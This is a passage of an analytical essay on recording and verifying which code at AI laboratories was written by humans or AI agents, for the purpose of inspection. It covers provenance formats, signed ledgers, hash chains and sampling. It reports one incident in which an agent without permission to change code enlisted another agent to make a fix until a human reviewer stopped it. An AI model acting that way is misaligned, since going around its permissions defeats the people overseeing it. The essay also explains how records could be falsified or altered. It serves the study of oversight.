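Rebasing would normally break this link, because the new commits have no notes. Git AI therefore goes through the new commits in order, matches their lines to the old records and writes new notes. When somebody squashes several commits, Git AI combines their lists. If Maya made two of the commits and an agent made three, the squashed commit would have a note listing only the agent's lines. Git AI runs on the programmers' own machines, so an inspector should check that this also works when the hosting server squashes the commits.

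Git notes have two weaknesses as evidence. An ordinary clone leaves them out, so an inspector has to fetch them separately. Because a note isn't part of the commit, someone can also change or delete it without changing the commit's ID.

Git AI's *Track AI Code all the way to production* announces that the project is now part of OpenAI, whose agents it tracks. Four Signals' *Same mission, bigger stage* (2026), a summary of a report in The New Stack, adds that the co-founders are joining the Codex team to build tools that show businesses how well agents perform and whether the tokens are worth the money. An inspection would need much of the same data, but a business that wants to measure its spending has little reason to falsify the records.

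### What other formats record

In July 2026, Diomidis Spinellis proposed a simpler method that needs no special software. His *Documenting AI-generated code commits* asks developers to end the commit message with lines giving the tool, the model, a summary of the task, the prompts and the number of tokens. Another line gives the AI's role, such as "code-generation", "code-review" or "design". In the example, a user asks Codex to add a small space below a title and then to increase it.

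The role could help an inspector tell whether an agent chose the research step, though the prompts would be better evidence. A prompt like "Halve the limit on line 212" leaves the agent much less choice than "find a way to make training more stable". Spinellis's format doesn't list lines, so an inspector can't use it to separate Maya's edits from the agent's within a commit. He also allows people to put the same information in a Git note to keep messages short. The message is the better place for an inspector because changing it changes the commit's ID.

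Cursor's *Agent Trace* proposes a common format in which different companies' tools would label each contribution as human, AI, mixed or unknown. According to Morph's *Agent Trace*, a record also includes the line numbers, the model, a link to the conversation and a hash of the code. The hash is for finding code that has moved to another file. It wouldn't protect the record from tampering, because it uses Murmur3, a function that wasn't designed to resist forgery.

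*agentdiff*, another open-source tool, signs each record with a cryptographic key. The formats compare as follows:

| Format | Agent and model | Prompt | Lines | AI's role | Where the record is |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Git AI | Both | Linked to each line | Yes | No | Git note |
| Spinellis's headers | Both | Full text | No | Yes | Commit message or Git note |
| Agent Trace | At least the model | Link to the conversation | Yes | No | Wherever the tool's developer chooses |
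| agentdiff | Both | Excerpt | Yes | No | Signed record in the repository |

An agreement couldn't yet rely on a settled standard. In April 2026, Thoughtworks' *Agent Trace* put Cursor's format in its "Assess" category and reported early interest from teams. Classmethod's *Tracing the Lineage of AI Code with Agent Trace × Jujutsu* reports that no established tool existed for reading the records. Birkholz and Heldt's *Verifiable Agent Conversations* (2026) proposes a format that combines the origin of each file with a replay of the session that produced it. The format is based on 1,452 sessions from five coding agents, but it is still a draft.

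All of these formats describe code that somebody keeps. Zed's *Software Is Made Between Commits* announces DeltaDB, which is meant to record every operation between commits. Such a system could preserve the three fixes Maya tried and dropped before her eleven lines, but only if she made them somewhere it covers.

### Making the records hard to alter

The first step is to give each agent its own account and signing key, and to keep Maya's key where her agent can't use it. This would be practical at a leading laboratory. Clinton writes in *How Anthropic secures its AI-native software development lifecycle* that Anthropic's developers already work on remote machines and that each agent should have a single-purpose identity with as few permissions as possible. Anthropic also records every tool call, automated approval and message between agents in a central security log.

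An incident Clinton describes shows why the messages matter. An agent that investigates faults had no permission to change code. After a model upgrade, it contacted another Claude agent on its own initiative and asked it to make the fix. A human reviewer caught the request. If the change had gone through, a signature would have identified the second agent but not the first, which had decided what to do.

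Next, the server could refuse a push unless every changed line has a label and the record is signed with the right key. This would catch forgotten labels and broken tools, but not false labels. If Maya marks an agent's lines as her own, the server would still accept the push.

The laboratory also has to protect the history of each branch. The open-source project gittuf adds a signed log to a Git repository, with an entry each time a branch moves. Each entry names the branch and its new commit and links to the previous entry, so anyone with a copy can check whether the branch has moved without an entry. Gittuf can also restrict which files each key can be used to change. A laboratory could use this to require a researcher's key for any change to the folder with the learning algorithm.

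SLSA, a set of security levels for software supply chains, has similar requirements for source code. The lowest level requires version control. The next levels require the system to preserve the history and issue evidence about each new version, then to enforce the organisation's rules continuously. The highest also requires two people to agree to each change. These requirements protect a project from intruders and rogue employees. They don't depend on who wrote the code, so an agent's work could meet the highest level if two people approved it.

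The signed ledger that Scher suggests would go further by letting inspectors audit an organisation's code later. He cites Philippe, Glaser and Felten, who proposed a related method for nuclear arms control in 2019. A state would first commit to a complete declaration of its sites and weapons in a form that nobody could read. It would then reveal the declaration one part at a time, and the other side could check that each part matched the original.

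### How an inspector notices a deleted entry

A ledger like this links its entries with hashes, much as Git links commits. A real hash function covers the full text of each entry, but simple arithmetic can show how the link works. Multiply the previous hash by 7, add the number of lines changed and keep the last two digits, starting from a previous hash of 0:

| Entry | Who made the change | Lines changed | Original hash | Hash after somebody deletes entry 2 |
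|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Maya | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 2 | An agent | 11 | 51 | (deleted) |
| 3 | Ben | 5 | 62 | 45 |
| 4 | Maya | 8 | 42 | 23 |

Suppose the laboratory gave an inspector the latest hash, 62, after entry 3. Somebody later deletes the agent's entry and recalculates the later hashes. The new log is consistent, but no entry produces 62, so the inspector knows that something in the first three entries has changed.

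An inspector who held only the first hash, 20, wouldn't notice the change, because that hash is the same in both versions. The laboratory should also send hashes often, because hashes sent only occasionally, like occasional copies of a repository, can miss changes made between one and the next.

The two-digit formula is easy to cheat. Changing Ben's 5 lines to 22 gives 62 again. Real ledgers use hash functions with a vast number of possible results, and nobody knows a practical way to find a change that keeps the result the same.

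### Showing hashes instead of code

The inspector could hold the number 62 without reading any code. This is the main answer to laboratories that fear exposing trade secrets. They can hand over hashes as they work and reveal entries only when an inspector asks about them.

An inspector could guess a very short entry from its hash. If an entry contained only a known commit ID and the word "human" or "agent", the inspector could hash both versions and see which one matched. The laboratory can prevent this by adding a secret random number to each entry before hashing it, and revealing the number when it reveals the entry.

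The laboratory can also reveal one entry without the others. It hashes the entries in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, until one hash remains, which it gives to the inspector. To prove later that an entry was included, it supplies the entry and one neighbouring hash from each round. Anthropic (2026) reports that it merged over 30,000 changes a day in September 2026. With one entry per change, 30,000 entries take 15 rounds, so each proof needs only 15 extra hashes.

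With records made at commit time, an inspector could choose entries at random after the laboratory had committed to all of them. If 1% of 30,000 entries had false labels, a random sample of 300 would include at least one of them about 95% of the time. The inspector would still need session logs or other evidence to recognise that a label was false.

### A permanent record of a false statement

All these methods protect a record once it has been made, but they can't ensure that it is accurate. If the ledger records an agent's edit as Maya's, the signatures and hashes will preserve that mistake indefinitely.

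This can easily happen by accident. The first full version of Git AI counts any change between an agent's reported edits as a person's. That includes code from an agent that Git AI doesn't support, code that Maya copies from a chat window, and changes by an ordinary formatting program. That version supported three agents, and Git AI's website now lists ten, but the tool wouldn't cover a laboratory's unreleased agents unless somebody connected them.

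A better system would use "unknown" as a class of its own, as Cursor does for code whose origin nobody can determine. "Human" would then be a claim that needs evidence. Suppose that a laboratory has 1,000 commits, and agents reported 700 of them:

| Rule for the other 300 commits | Agent | Human | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count them as human | 700 | 300 | 0 |
| Require evidence, which exists for 120 | 700 | 120 | 180 |

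The first rule gives an agent share of exactly 70%. The second gives a range of 70% to 88%, assuming the evidence is sound. The range reflects the uncertainty more accurately, and it shows the inspector which 180 commits to sample.

Evidence of human authorship is hard to define, though. An editor could record every keystroke, including deletions and corrections, but somebody retyping an agent's code from another screen could produce much the same recording. Scher mentions having researchers work in secured rooms without personal devices, which would make such retyping harder, but ranks this last of his twelve measures for declared organisations. He also suggests that researchers register their plans with inspectors in advance. If Maya had registered her idea before any agent session on the subject, that would support her claim to have chosen the research step, although an agent outside the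 system might have suggested it.

It seems sensible to require this evidence only where it matters whether a human or an AI agent made the change, such as for changes to the learning algorithm. An unknown label on one of these changes should lead to questions, because a crashed tool could explain it. The agreement could also limit the share of these changes labelled unknown, and penalise the laboratory for exceeding the limit or for deleting session logs early.

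### Cost, privacy and control of the tools

Recording edits needn't slow programmers down much. Git AI is designed to add less than a tenth of a second to common commands and less than a second to large rebases. Storage isn't a serious obstacle either. If each of 30,000 daily changes had a megabyte of session logs, a year's records would total about 11 terabytes, which is very little for a company that trains large models. It would take more work to connect every internal tool and keep the connections working as the tools change.

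Surveillance is a more serious objection. Prompts can reveal what employees don't understand, and a manager could use line counts to rank them. Git AI doesn't record keystrokes or watch files in the background, which protects programmers but leaves it with no positive evidence that a person wrote anything. An agreement could require full logs from agents and much less from people, but more code would then be labeled unknown. Automated review could protect both staff and trade secrets if a person saw the logs only when needed, though Scher warns that verification could still lead to excessive surveillance and leaks.

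The most difficult objection is that the laboratory being inspected would run the tools. The largest laboratories are also taking more control of the systems that store their code. Anthropic, for example, replaced Git for its main repository with Scion, which it built itself. InfoQ's *How Anthropic Redesigned Source Control for AI-Driven Development* (2026) reports that Scion moves work from individual machines to central servers, so programmers keep less data locally. Centralizing work this way gives a laboratory one convenient place to enforce labels but leaves fewer independent copies to check them against. Tools built for Git, including Git AI and gittuf, might also need adapting.

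OpenAI still uses Git's format but stores its code with Pando, server software it built itself (OpenAI, 2026). In November 2026, it announced that it would buy Pierre, a company that makes a code-storage service. Together with Git AI, these moves could give one laboratory control of the agent, the record of what the agent wrote, and the server that stores the code and the record.

If such a system is open source, inspectors could read its code and check that the laboratory runs the same version. They could also have agents make test commits, as they would to check declared markers, ideally without warning the staff who run the log.
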